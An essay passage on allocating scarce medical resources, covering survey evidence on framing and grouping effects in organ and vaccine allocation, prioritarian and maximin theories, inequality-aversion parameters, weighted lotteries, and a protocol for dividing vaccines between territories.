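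Ubel, Baron and Asch (2001), in *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect*, varied the coverage, the order of the scenarios and whether the patients belonged to the same state or to different ones. People again preferred the wider test more strongly when it covered the whole population than when it covered half. Their preference therefore depends heavily on how the population is defined, which can be arbitrary. Testing everyone in one of two equally sized states is the same as testing half of their combined population.

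### Livers for patients with different prognoses

The patients in the screening studies are all alike, but other experiments were closer to the transplant example, in which one group does better with a new organ. Ubel and Loewenstein (1996), in *Distributing scarce livers*, asked members of the public to divide livers between such groups and explain their decisions. People put a very high value on giving everyone a chance, even when it meant saving significantly fewer lives.

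In *Public perceptions of the importance of prognosis in allocating transplantable livers*, a survey about transplants for children, prospective jurors were less likely to divide the livers equally when the gap between the two groups' chances of survival was larger. But even when the chances differed by 60 percentage points, fewer than a quarter of the jurors gave every liver to the group with the better chance. With 100 livers and chances of 80% and 20%, for example, giving them all to the first group would save 80 children, and equal shares would save 50.

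*One and done?* describes similar results for patients who need a second transplant after the first has failed. In an American survey, people preferred to give livers to those with better prognoses, but fewer than one in five would give none to the retransplant candidates. At a British university, 91% of the employees who answered a survey agreed that a patient's ability to survive and benefit was an important criterion, but an overwhelming majority wouldn't exclude retransplant candidates.

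So most people treat a better prognosis as a reason to give a group more, but not as a reason to give the other group nothing. Broome's formula likewise gives both groups a share, with more for the group with the better prognosis, when it divides the livers 70 to 30.

Some of these people may have got the arithmetic wrong, however. The jurors' willingness to go by prognosis depended partly on whether they understood how to use the information. One person might divide the livers 70 to 30 because it seems fair, and another because they believe that matching the shares to the chances saves the most patients. Only the second person would have a reason to change their answer on learning that this split saves 58 people when 70 could be saved.

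### Twelve patients, one group or two

In the liver studies, people divided organs between groups. Colby, DeWitt and Chapman, in *Grouping Promotes Equality* (2015), suspected that the grouping itself encouraged people to divide them equally. In their first study, 470 people allocated six kidneys among twelve patients, shown as photographs with first names. The six patients on the left of the screen had a high chance of a successful transplant, and the six on the right had a low chance. Some participants saw these chances as a label above each set of six, and others saw them under each photograph. Separately, some participants typed how many kidneys each set should get, and others clicked on the individual patients who should get one.

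When the chances appeared under each photograph, 64% of participants gave all six kidneys to the high-chance patients, compared with 46% when the chances appeared as group labels. When participants chose individual patients, 64% did so, compared with 47% when they typed in totals for the groups. The figure was 75% with individual labels and individual choices, and 40% with group labels and group totals. The patients and their prospects were the same throughout. The earlier studies had used group labels and group totals, the format in which people are least willing to allocate by prognosis.

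Two further studies tested the effect of grouping alone. Everyone now saw each patient's chance of success and chose individual patients. For some participants, all twelve patients appeared under one heading, such as "Mountainview-Sunnyvale Hospital". For others, a line divided them into Mountainview Hospital and Sunnyvale Hospital, with all the high-chance patients in one and all the low-chance patients in the other. The third study used the headings "high chance of success" and "low chance of success", which repeated information already shown under the photographs. The table shows how many participants gave all six kidneys to the high-chance patients.

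| Version | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Second study (246 people), with photographs, names and ages | 39% | 31% |
| Second study, without them | 87% | 73% |
| Third study (1,000 people), high-chance patients on the right | 85% | 71% |
| Third study, high-chance patients on the left | 76% | 68% |

Splitting the patients into two groups lowered the figure by 8 to 14 percentage points every time, and also lowered it in a supplementary study that grouped patients by month of birth. In the second study, removing the photographs, names and ages made a much bigger difference than removing the dividing line.

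In the third study, Colby and colleagues also asked participants to explain their decisions. People who saw two groups were not significantly more likely to mention fairness than people who saw one (8% against 5%), but they more often mentioned a patient's age, sex, race or appearance (20% against 13%). Colby and colleagues think these explanations are rationalisations. They suggest people feel reluctant to give everything to one group, then look for something about a patient in the other group that would justify giving that patient a kidney. In support of this, people still gave some kidneys to low-chance patients in the version without photographs, names or ages to use as reasons.

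Even in the most group-based version of the first study, participants gave an average of 4.8 of the six kidneys to the high-chance patients. Since 40% of them gave all six, the others must have given about four on average, a compromise between an equal division and the one that would save the most patients.

### An even split over whatever is listed

Psychologists have found this kind of compromise in other decisions. According to *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, people's allocations usually fall between what they want for particular recipients and an equal division among the options listed. In one experiment, graduate students divided financial aid among six income brackets. Some saw five brackets up to $75,000 a year and one above it, while others saw one up to $75,000 and five above it. An even split across the six brackets would give families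 below $75,000 five-sixths of the money on the first form and one-sixth on the second.

The same could happen with the vaccine. Suppose an official tends to divide doses evenly among the age bands listed on a form. If the form lists the high-risk group as three bands and the low-risk group as one, the high-risk group will get 7,500 doses, and the vaccine will prevent 400 deaths across both groups. If the form instead lists the high-risk group as one band and the low-risk group as three, the high-risk group will get 2,500 doses, and the vaccine will prevent only 200 deaths.

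People may judge distributions the same way they make them. *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* proposes that people judge a distribution by how far it departs from equality between the groups they are shown, without allowing enough for the groups' different sizes. In its first study, with 391 participants, people's judgements about the wealth of an unnamed country changed with how the researchers divided the population.

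Many people also like an even split because it lets them avoid a hard decision. Ubel describes a survey about two treatments that cost the same. One offered a considerable benefit to moderately ill people, and the other a modest benefit to severely ill people. When respondents had to give most of the money to one treatment, 60% chose the moderately ill and 40% the severely ill. When they could divide the money equally, 75% did.

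### Rich and poor

Researchers have also asked about groups whose health is unequal to begin with. In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) surveyed 965 American adults in 2023. Each person chose seven times between two government programmes. Programme A always added seven healthy years to the lives of the richest fifth of the population and three to the lives of the poorest fifth. Programme B always added three healthy years for the richest fifth, but the number it added for the poorest fifth fell by one with each question, from eight to two.

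Someone who only wanted the largest total would choose B in the first question, be indifferent in the second, and choose A from then on. Only six of the 440 people whose answers Shimamoto and colleagues could classify fitted this pattern. About 66% were willing to give up some total health to reduce the inequality, compared with about 80% in Britain and Japan. The median respondent valued a gain for the poorest fifth six or seven times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth (an epsilon of about 9).

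Another 33% of the Americans favoured the rich, and 41% were what Shimamoto and colleagues call strict egalitarians, who levelled down by choosing B even when the poorest gained nothing and the richest lost four years. But 154 people chose B all seven times and 132 chose A all seven times, so about two-thirds of the 440 gave the same answer to every question. Some of them may have held extreme views, but Shimamoto and colleagues acknowledge that repeating one answer is also the quickest way to finish a survey. People who took longer over the questionnaire gave less extreme answers. More than half of the original sample had answered too inconsistently to classify.

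*Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* (Slejko, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), another American survey, let people answer only if they first passed a comprehension test on the graphs. Of the 1,290 people analysed, 88% were averse to inequality and only 9% favoured the better-off. The weight on gains to the worse-off was again between six and seven. The two surveys described the disadvantaged group differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that much of the apparent support for favouring the rich came from confusion or haste.

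Abstract questions may also be part of the reason people choose to level down. Ali, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2017), in *How robust are value judgments of health inequality aversion?*, found that the proportion of people with extreme aversion to inequality fell by 19 percentage points when the question described a specific health programme, though the median respondent was still averse to inequality in every version. Comerford (2023), in *Public preferences to trade off gains in total health for health equality*, compared an abstract question with one about Covid-19, where rationing was really necessary, in a sample of 495 American and British respondents. Fewer people chose to level down in the Covid-19 version.

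*What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions* (Meulman, Rotteveel and colleagues, 2026) found less enthusiasm for favouring the poor. In the study, 614 adults made twelve choices between pairs of health programmes, which differed in their total benefit, their cost in insurance premiums, whether they prevented or cured illness, and how they divided the benefit between the richer and poorer halves of 10,000 patients. The division mattered most to respondents, and on average they wanted it to be equal. They would accept a programme that gave three-quarters of the benefit to the poorer half only if it added about 14,000 more healthy years, or 1.4 per patient. About 27% of respondents mainly wanted equal gains, 29% liked programmes that helped the poor at least equally, 24% mostly wanted the greatest total benefit and 20% cared most about their premiums.

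Equal gains would leave the health gap between rich and poor unchanged. In the Netherlands, the richest fifth can expect about 21 more years of good health than the poorest fifth. Equal gains were also popular in *Allocating health care resources*, an experiment whose participants, mostly law and business students, chose them more often than any other rule in 11 of 16 situations. The students might have liked the rule less for the vaccine, where it favours the people in less danger. They were shown a list of health gains and made the gains equal, just as people shown a list of groups share things among the groups.

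### Small gains for many or large gains for a few

People's wish to spread benefits may also depend on how large the benefits are. Fang, Su and Wu (2025), in *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, asked 500 Chinese adults to compare programmes that each added 100 years of healthy life in total, ranging from one year each for 100 people to 50 years each for two people. For each programme, respondents said how many people would have to gain ten years each for the result to be equally good. Someone who cares only about the total would always answer ten. When each person gained one year, 89% of answers favoured spreading the benefit more widely. When each person gained 20 years, 78% favoured concentrating it. Fang and colleagues estimate that the preference switches from spreading to concentrating at a gain of 4.6 years per person.

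The limits on respondents' answers may have produced this result. Respondents could answer at most 100 for one-year gains, 50 for two-year gains, 20 for five-year gains and 200 for the largest gains. A person who always picked a number near the middle of the range would seem to favour spreading small gains, to be neutral at five years and to favour concentrating large ones, which is roughly what Fang and colleagues found. Answers about the largest gains were also unreliable when people repeated the survey two weeks later. Earlier studies in Norway and Spain found nearly the opposite, with people concentrating very small gains and spreading larger ones.

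### A principle or a habit?

People in these experiments may hold a principle of equality and apply it imperfectly, or they may habitually divide things evenly and find reasons afterwards. A habit explains the effect of grouping better, because putting two hospital names above the photographs of twelve patients doesn't give any of them a new claim.

If the habit of dividing things equally is important, people should care more about total benefit when they can't divide anything. In Sullivan's *Eliciting Preferences over Life and Death* (2020), 311 people decided which of two cats with kidney failure should get a transplant, knowing that one participant's choices would direct $12,000 towards a real operation. The main questions required them to pick one cat. About 80% chose the cat that would live longer without a transplant, provided the transplant gave it enough extra time, and only 4.5%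 always chose the cat that would die first. People may treat cats differently from human patients. Sullivan also asked hypothetical questions, and although 46% of participants made a different choice when the transplant was real, the overall pattern was the same.

Habit doesn't explain everything, though. Most people who chose the cheap screening test said they did so for the sake of equity, and ethicists, who think about such questions for a living, chose it nearly as often as jurors. Sullivan found that 84% of the people who favoured equal survival for the cats also favoured equal payments to other participants, which suggests a lasting attitude. (A habit of splitting evenly would show up with money as well.)

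Most people don't like lotteries when there isn't enough for everyone, though anyone with a general principle of equality should. Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery or Triage?*, asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 doses of Covid-19 vaccine for 1,000 nurses. Half read that the clinic would draw names, and on average rated the plan's appropriateness at 37 out of 100. The other half read that independent doctors would choose the nurses who would benefit most, and rated that plan at 61. The doctors' plan scored higher in every country. In an earlier Dutch experiment, most students said that two patients equally deserved the only hospital bed, but only 17% chose to toss a coin.

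This may partly explain the 1996 result. Giving the better test to half the population means choosing who gets it, and some people may have disliked the draw more than they valued equality. The nurses' case, in which respondents preferred to allocate by benefit, is also close to the vaccine example because it has half as many doses as people.

The simplest explanation of the organ studies is that many people don't want a recognisable group to get nothing. This explains why they gave the low-chance patients a third of the kidneys instead of half. It also explains the effect of grouping, since patients scattered through a single list don't look like a group being abandoned. The obvious weakness of this as a moral view is that if two kidneys go to six low-chance patients, the other four still get nothing, and a kidney for someone else in their group does little for them.

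### What the answers can show

Persad (2017), in *Public Preferences About Fairness and the Ethics of Allocating Scarce Medical Interventions*, gives two reasons why a survey can't settle how we should allocate medicine. First, if the right answer were whatever most people believed, a society could never be mistaken, yet most Americans may once have thought that slaves shouldn't receive scarce treatment. Second, people who are asked what society should do don't look up other surveys but think about what would be right, so using a survey already assumes that deliberation is the way to find out. Persad also argues that a survey of experts can't settle the question, since allocation is a matter of values, not a technical one. On this view, the cheap test isn't right just because 53% of the ethicists chose it.

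Some popular preferences are hard to defend. Gavi's *Would you save more lives or more years of life?* describes an experiment in which over 14,000 people in 12 countries chose between vaccinating one 55-year-old and one or more 75-year-olds. On average, they valued saving the 55-year-old as much as saving about two and a half 75-year-olds, whereas maximising years of life would imply three. But when the older person had a job and the younger one didn't, many respondents preferred to save the older person, which few health services would want to adopt as a rule.

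Surveys can still provide evidence for a moral argument. Philosophers often test principles against people's reactions to cases, and a theory should explain reactions that are widespread and stable. Reactions that change with the order of the questions carry less weight. In 1996, Ubel and his co-authors concluded that it might not be possible to set priorities by cost-effectiveness without making explicit allowance for equity. Ubel later came to think that many of the values people express in these surveys are "fragile at best or even psychological quirks", and that cost-effectiveness is the most rational and ethical way to set limits.

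The framing effects don't by themselves justify Ubel's later view. Support for the cheap test fell from 56% to 27% when its coverage changed, which means support for the better test rose from 44% to 73%. The preference for saving the most lives therefore depends just as much on framing. We need a separate argument to decide which version of a question brings out people's better judgement. There is a good one for the kidneys, because the hospital names are irrelevant to what any patient needs or could gain. A good argument is harder to find for the screening tests, since whether a service covers everyone might reasonably matter.

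Surveys are more useful for predicting which policies people will accept. Officials might want to know, for example, whether people would stop donating livers if surgeons always chose the patients with the best prognosis. But they should word the question carefully, because dividing patients into groups will probably make the policy look less acceptable than describing them individually.

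## Rules that combine benefit and equality

In the liver studies, most people gave the patients with the poorer prognosis some organs, but fewer than the others. Neither equal shares nor greatest expected benefit leads to that division. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules that can, and many of them start from the idea that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is.

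### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism, or the Priority View, is the claim that we have stronger reasons to benefit people the worse off they are, as Parfit (2012) puts it in *Another Defence of the Priority View*. Suppose you can help Tom, who is very badly off, or give a slightly larger benefit to Ted, who is very well off. A utilitarian would help Ted. An egalitarian would help Tom, partly to narrow the gap between them. A prioritarian would help Tom because he is badly off, and would have just as strong a reason if Ted were no better off than Tom. Parfit compares Tom to a mountaineer who struggles to breathe because of the altitude, and who would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down.

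The vaccine example shows how egalitarians and prioritarians differ. Suppose the high-risk group has had all 10,000 doses, leaving 500 expected deaths there and 200 in the low-risk group. A second batch of 10,000 then arrives that only the low-risk group can use. The new doses would prevent 100 deaths and widen the gap between the groups from 300 deaths to 400. Someone who cared only about the gap would leave them unused. A more moderate egalitarian would use them but count the wider gap as a drawback. A prioritarian would see no drawback, because nobody loses anything.

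Egalitarians and prioritarians can also agree for different reasons. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) describes a world whose two halves don't know about each other. Either one half is at a well-being level of 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. You might prefer the second outcome although its average is lower. Their ignorance of each other rules out envy as the reason. An egalitarian has to say that the inequality is bad in itself, while a prioritarian can say that a gain of 40 for people at 100 matters more than a loss of 60 for people at 200.

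Maximin is the extreme version, which gives the worst off absolute priority. Rawls applied it to social institutions as the "difference principle", which ranks institutions by how well the worst-off people do under them. Maximin also differs from equality, because it never favours making the better off worse off unless the worst off gain. Simple maximin ranks using the second batch of vaccine and leaving it unused equally, because the high-risk group's survival is 95% either way. Rawls's fuller version breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off people, so it favours using the doses.

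For the first batch, all these views agree with the utilitarian. The high-risk group is worse off and gains more from each dose, so extra weight for the worse off strengthens the case for giving that group the whole supply. The views would disagree if the vaccine worked badly in the high-risk group. If a dose cut that group's risk only from 10% to 9.5%, a prioritarian would send the doses there only if they valued a high-risk life more than twice as much as a low-risk life, while a follower of maximin would send them there anyway.

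### Who is worse off?

In the liver example, the answer depends on what "worse off" means. If it refers to the patients' condition before surgery, all 200 are equally badly off, so giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't change the result. Maximin also gives a tie, and Daniels (1998), in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, suggests breaking such ties in favour of the people who would gain most. The 70% group then gets every liver, and 70 people survive.

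Alternatively, the worse off could be the people with the lower chance of surviving once the surgeons have chosen an allocation. Maximin then requires equal chances of survival, which means giving 70 livers to the 30% group and saving 42 people in total.

We could also compare how well off people are over their whole lives. If other illnesses explain the poor prognosis, the 30% group may be worse off however the livers are allocated. Maximin would then give that group all 100 livers and save only 30 people. A less extreme prioritarian would do the same only if they gave a life in that group more than 7/3 the weight of a life in the other.

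Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, uses a similar case against Rawls. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argues that under the difference principle the drug should go to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, whereas by common sense it should go to the other. But who counts as less fortunate here also depends on what we compare. Both patients will die without the drug, and the cancer patient is worse off only if we take the cancer into account.

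Rawls replied that maximin is a principle for large-scale questions and doesn't cover how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi thought this a very poor defence. He pointed out that a whole country has to decide whether its medical staff should give priority to the most hopelessly sick or to those who would benefit most, and that this choice affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people it takes before morality changes. This is a little unfair, because Rawls's distinction is less about numbers than about the basic institutions that shape people's lives. But a national health service could well be one of those institutions, so Harsanyi's larger example is a good one. At the least, surgeons who want to use maximin can't just cite Rawls in support.

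Parfit doesn't think priority should depend on people's chances. Suppose it is equally likely that Tom is at 10 and Ted at 80, or the other way round. You can raise whoever is at 10 to 20, or whoever is at 80 to 91. Each man's expected level is 50 if you help the worse-off one and 50.5 if you help the better-off one. Parfit would still help the worse-off one, because one of them really is at 10. His rule for uncertain cases is to weight each possible benefit by how badly off its recipient would be, then multiply by its probability. If all the liver patients are equally badly off without a transplant, this rule gives every liver to the 70% group. A prioritarian who wants to help the 30% group has to give weight to their chances, or to their whole lives, instead.

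### A scale from benefit to equality

Economists often express priority as a number. In 1970 Anthony Atkinson proposed measuring inequality with a family of functions that covers everything from pure adding to near-maximin. Applied to survival, the value of an allocation is

W = the sum over groups of h^(1 − ε)/(1 − ε),

where h is a group's survival rate and ε (epsilon) is the decision-maker's aversion to inequality. When ε is 1, this formula would divide by zero, and economists use the logarithm of h instead. When ε is 0, W is just the sum of the survival rates, as a utilitarian would want. As ε rises, gains to the group with the lower rate count for more. If one group's survival rate is half the other's, an extra percentage point for it counts twice as much when ε is 1 and four times as much when ε is 2.

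Suppose the surgeons give a livers to the 70% group and b to the 30% group. At the best split, one more liver must do the same weighted good in either group:

0.7 × (0.7a)^−ε = 0.3 × (0.3b)^−ε.

Rearranging gives (0.3b/0.7a)^ε = 0.3/0.7, and therefore

b/a = (0.3/0.7)^(1/ε − 1).

| Epsilon | Livers, 70% group / 30% group | Survivors in each | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 0 | 70 and 0 | 70 |
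| 0.5 | 70 / 30 | 49 and 9 | 58 |
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 35 and 15 | 50 |
| 2 | about 40 / 60 | 28 and 18 | 46 |
| Very large | 30 / 70 | 21 and 21 | 42 |

Equal shares correspond to ε = 1 on this scale. At that value, the decision-maker values equal proportional gains equally, and giving a group 10% more livers raises its survival by 10% whatever its prognosis, so prognosis does not affect the allocation. Equal shares are therefore a compromise on this scale rather than the egalitarian extreme, and someone who wants more equal survival should object to them.

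We can test the scale by changing the gap between the groups. The next table shows how many of 100 livers would go to the group with the poorer prognosis.

| Epsilon | Chances of 51% and 49% | 70% and 30% | 70% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 30 | 1 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 51 | 60 | 89 |
| Very large | 51 | 70 | 99 |

When ε is above 1, the group that benefits less from the livers gets more of them. With chances of 70% and 1% and an ε of 2, the surgeons would save about eight people when they could have saved 70. I doubt many people would defend this. When ε is 1, half the livers go to the group with a 1% chance, whose patients will almost certainly die anyway. Only values between 0 and 1 reduce a group's share gradually as its prognosis gets worse. These values also avoid the sudden jump that the patient with a 49% chance complained about, since that patient's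 group gets 49 livers when ε is 0.5.

### Weights in health economics

Health economists use the same functions to judge whole programmes. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, 2015) demonstrates the method on England's bowel cancer screening programme, which posts a test kit every two years to people aged 60 to 74. People in poorer areas are much less likely to return the kit.

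Asaria and colleagues first estimate how much health each group can expect over a lifetime without screening. This ranged from about 60 quality-adjusted years for men in the most deprived fifth of areas to about 72 for men in the least deprived. They then work out how much health each option adds, and how much is lost because the money cannot be spent on other care. Standard screening would cost £72 million over the lifetimes of a million people. At £20,000 per quality-adjusted year, that means 3,600 years lost elsewhere, which they spread equally over everyone. Next, they decide which differences in health are unfair. They might, for example, accept the difference between men and women but not the one between rich and poor areas.

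The main choice was between two reminder letters. A basic letter to everyone would cost £3.50 per letter and raise uptake by 6 percentage points. A more personal letter, sent only to deprived areas and areas with the most residents from the Indian subcontinent, would cost £7 and raise uptake there by 12 points. The letter to everyone is a kind of equal share and also does the most good in total, about 1,000 more quality-adjusted life years per million people, but the targeted letter leaves health more equal.

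To compare them, Asaria and colleagues calculate the level of health that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. In the transplant example with ε = 2, survival rates of 35% and 15% are worth as much as 21% for both groups, although the unequal rates produce eight more survivors. The letter to everyone scores higher until ε reaches about 8, after which the targeted letter does. A survey of the English public had put ε at about 11, which favours the targeted letter.

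The answer also depends on other assumptions. If the least healthy group bore all the costs, a planner with an ε of 30 would prefer no screening. If differences between rich and poor areas counted as fair, sending the letter to everyone would be the best option at every level of aversion in the comparison. Asaria and colleagues leave these judgements to decision-makers and aim only to show what follows from each. This is useful, but a planner must decide what is unfair before the method can identify a fair allocation.

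### When the weight depends on scarcity

With Atkinson's functions, a planner divides a resource in the same proportions however much is available. For any given ε, 50 livers would be split in the same proportions as 100. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, think this is wrong for emergencies. Hospitals often treat the sickest first in normal times, but crisis guidelines tend to favour the patients most likely to survive. When floods cut off Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans in 2005, its staff evacuated the patients who could walk first and the critically ill last.

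In their model, the planner mixes the average chance of survival, m, with the chance of the worst-off patient, w. The weight on the worst-off patient is the overall level of welfare, v:

v = (1 − v) × m + v × w, which gives v = m/(1 + m − w).

The worst off count for more when things are going better overall. The equation has only one solution, even though v is defined in terms of itself.

With their numbers, a ventilator doubles a patient's chance of surviving, from 50% to 100% for stronger patients and from 10% to 20% for vulnerable ones. Suppose there are 1,000 patients, 200 of them vulnerable.

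| Ventilators | Who comes first | Survivors | Worst-off patient's chance | Welfare (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | Stronger patients | 770 | 10% | 0.461 |
| 700 | Vulnerable patients | 690 | 20% | 0.463 |
| 500 | Stronger patients | 670 | 10% | 0.427 |
| 500 | Vulnerable patients | 590 | 20% | 0.424 |

The planner puts the vulnerable first with 700 ventilators but the stronger patients first with 500, switching at 600. Putting the vulnerable first means 80 fewer people survive in both cases, and the planner accepts this loss when 770 people could survive but not when 670 could. With fewer than 200 ventilators the stronger patients always come first, but for a less attractive reason. In the model, w depends only on the worst-off patient, so treating 199 of the 200 vulnerable patients does not raise w.

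Echenique and colleagues also work out the opposite rule, under which the worst off count for more as things get worse. They think it fits some decisions about schools. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, for example, Indonesia gave scholarships to its poorest students to keep them from dropping out. The mathematics works for both rules, so a planner can't use it to choose between them.

Crisis guidelines may not reflect a change in values. In normal times, a patient who isn't first in the queue usually gets treated a little later, so treating the sickest first causes few extra deaths. In a crisis, the people who wait may die. A planner with the same ε throughout, or even a utilitarian, could therefore treat the sickest first in normal times and those most likely to survive first in a crisis.

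### Fair chances or best outcomes

Daniels describes a conflict between giving people fair chances and getting the best outcome. Alice and Betty both need a heart transplant and will die within a week without one. With it, Alice can expect to live two years and Betty 20. Giving the heart to Betty does the most good, but Alice could ask why she should give up her only chance because somebody else would live longer. Daniels counts this among the "unsolved rationing problems", along with how much priority the sickest should have and when small benefits to many people outweigh large benefits to a few.

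The philosopher Dan Brock suggested a weighted lottery, with chances in proportion to the benefit. Alice would have a one in ten chance of getting the heart. On average this produces 18.2 years of life, compared with 20 if Betty always gets the heart and 11 if they toss a coin. Daniels once criticised such weights as arbitrary and falsely precise, but later thought them less so if people had discussed and agreed how much each reason should count.

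Choosing a weighted lottery amounts to choosing a value of epsilon. Segal (2004), in *Fair Bias*, proves that a society which maximises the sum of the square roots of people's expected benefits will give them chances in proportion to the size of the benefit, and that no other ranking of expected benefits always has this result. The sum of square roots is the case ε = 0.5, so that row of the table gives the same 70 to 30 split as Broome's theory does when claims follow expected benefit. Maximising the product of the expected benefits is the case ε = 1 and gives everyone an equal chance whatever their prognosis.

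Segal prefers the square roots, partly because of what the product implies when groups differ in size. Suppose a disaster threatens 1,001 islands, one with 1,000 people and the rest with one person each. A boat can carry 1,000 people but visit only one island. Maximising the product sends it to the crowded island only half the time, and otherwise it rescues only one person. With square roots, it goes to the crowded island 1,000 times out of 1,001.

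But the square-root rule counts prognosis twice. In the transplant example, the 30% group gets fewer livers, and a smaller share of its recipients survive. It ends up with 9 survivors to the other group's 49, although the prognoses differ only by 7 to 3. Segal accepts this because half of the effect comes from the lottery and half from nature. Someone who thinks a poor prognosis is bad luck enough would prefer equal chances, which give 15 survivors and 35.

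### Splitting the supply

A simpler compromise is to share part of the supply equally and send the rest where it does the most good, which gives some weight to both equality and benefit. In *Equality in the Allocation of Scarce Vaccines*, Saunders (2018) doesn't think that treating citizens impartially requires giving them equal chances, and argues for using vaccine as efficiently as equality allows, though he doesn't propose splitting the supply.

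| Part shared equally | Doses, high-risk / low-risk | Deaths prevented | Livers, 70% group / 30% group | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 / 0 | 500 | 100 / 0 | 70 |
| Half | 7,500 / 2,500 | 400 | 75 / 25 | 60 |
| All | 5,000 / 5,000 | 300 | 50 / 50 | 50 |

For every tenth of the supply that the planner shares equally, the planner saves two fewer lives with the livers and 20 fewer with the vaccine. Sharing 60% of the livers equally gives the same 70 to 30 split as ε = 0.5. No value of ε justifies sharing any of the vaccine equally, so a planner would need another reason to do so, such as public trust or the equal standing of citizens.

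A split is easy for everybody to understand, but it ignores how large the differences between people are. If surgeons shared half the livers equally, the group with the poorer prognosis would get 25 whether its chance was 49% or 1%, which is too few at 49% and too many at 1%. Surgeons could adjust the split to the prognoses, but then it would be no simpler than using an epsilon.

### Who sets the number?

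All of these compromises need somebody to choose a number. Parfit's lecture illustrates the difficulty. Suppose everyone could be at 150, or half could be at 200 and the other half at N. How low does N have to be before you prefer equality? Parfit thinks we may find this hard to answer when N is between roughly 120 and 150, and that people who value both equality and total benefit have no principled way to weigh them. On Atkinson's scale, someone who is indifferent at N = 100 has an ε of 0, at 112.5 an ε of 1, at 120 an ε of 2, and at about 132 an ε of 5. The range Parfit thinks may be hard therefore includes every ε from 2 to infinity.

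One way to choose ε is to survey the public, but an estimate for one kind of decision doesn't carry over to another. The English estimate of 11 is for health over a whole lifetime, and it means that an extra year for men in the most deprived areas counts about seven times as much as one for men in the least deprived. In the transplant example, the same ε gives the 30% group 68 livers, and only 43 people survive. Most people in the liver studies wanted to give that group less than half. The results differ because lifetime health of 60 and 72 years is fairly close as a ratio, while survival rates in the transplant example can be anywhere from zero upwards. In the version of the vaccine example where a dose barely helps the high-risk group, their survival is 90% against 98%, and ε has to be above 7 before they get any doses.

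Testing the numbers on imagined cases is more useful. The patients with a 1% chance are a reason to reject values above 1 for livers, and the patients with a 49% chance are a reason to reject 0. But this still leaves all the values in between, which would give the group with the poorer chance anywhere from almost no livers to almost half.

Daniels doubts that argument will soon settle the matter. When he put such choices to students and health professionals, a small minority always wanted the greatest benefit, another small minority always favoured the worst off, and the rest disagreed about how much benefit to give up. He thinks these differences come from people's wider moral views and will last. He proposes a fair procedure with four conditions, which he wrote for American health insurers deciding what to cover. Decision-makers should publish their decisions and reasons, rely only on reasons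 that everyone affected can accept as relevant, let people appeal, and submit to some regulation that enforces the other three conditions. Officials would find it harder to pick a number after seeing whom it favours, because they would have to defend it in public and apply it consistently, though the procedure wouldn't show that 0.5 is a better number than 0.4.

Setting ε to 0 is a choice that needs a defence, such as Harsanyi's theorem, although a utilitarian might say that it makes the problem disappear. Both this choice and maximin are easy to write down, but that doesn't make them less open to dispute.

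How much the choice of ε matters depends on the case. For the vaccine, every value gives the same allocation, and for the screening reminders a planner only has to decide whether ε is above or below 8. For the livers, every small change affects someone. Raising ε from 0.5 to 0.6 gives about six more livers to the 30% group and saves two or three fewer lives. An official who chose either value would find it hard to justify to the families who would have done better under the other.

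## Equal between whom: countries, regions or people

Governments and international agencies often send medicine to territories, which then decide who gets it. Giving each territory an equal share can leave two people at the same risk with very different chances of receiving the medicine.

Suppose the 20,000 people in the vaccine example live in two countries of 10,000 each. The older country has 8,000 of the high-risk people and 2,000 of the low-risk people, and the younger country has the reverse. If doses follow population, each country gets 5,000. Both vaccinate their high-risk people first. The younger country covers all 2,000 of them and has 3,000 doses left for people at low risk, while the older country runs out with 3,000 high-risk people unvaccinated. A high-risk person is certain to get a dose in the younger country but has a 62.5% chance in the older one. This division prevents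 380 deaths, 120 fewer than if every dose had gone to a high-risk person, wherever they lived.

### Two conditions and one protocol

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use a small example to show what was wrong with how governments shared out Covid-19 vaccine. Territories A and B have 60 doses between them, and A has twice as many people as B. The top priority class has 17 people in A and 23 in B, and the second has 64 in A and 16 in B.

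If doses are divided in proportion to population, A gets 40 and B gets 20. A vaccinates its 17 top-priority people and has 23 doses left for its second class. B has only 20 doses for the 23 people in its top class. So 23 people in A get a dose ahead of three people in B who have a higher priority, and anyone in B's top two classes could improve their chances by moving to A.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose two conditions to prevent this:

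1. If anyone in a priority class goes without in any territory, nobody in a lower class gets a dose in any territory.
2. The members of a class have the same vaccination rate in every territory.

They prove that exactly one method of dividing the doses satisfies both conditions, and call it the Priority-Equality protocol. The example shows why there is only one. Under the first condition, all 40 people in the top class, across the two territories, must get a dose before anyone in a lower class does. The remaining 20 of the 60 doses can't cover the 80 people in the second class, so nobody below that class gets any. Under the second condition, the same fraction of the second class must get a dose in each territory, which means a quarter, or 16 people in A and four in B. The planner has no choice at any step. A ends up with 33 doses and B with 27, although B has only a third of the population.

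Both conditions are needed. With only the first, A could receive all 20 doses for the second class, and with only the second, a planner could ignore priority and vaccinate the same percentage of every class.

We can't use the theorem to choose between equal shares and greatest expected benefit, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues take the priority classes and their order as given. They recommend the protocol only where experts and a legitimate authority have settled on an uncontroversial order. If all 200 liver patients are in one class, each has an equal chance of a liver and 50 survive on average. If the 70% group is in a higher class, it gets every liver. Both allocations satisfy the two conditions, which only require that the patients' addresses make no difference.

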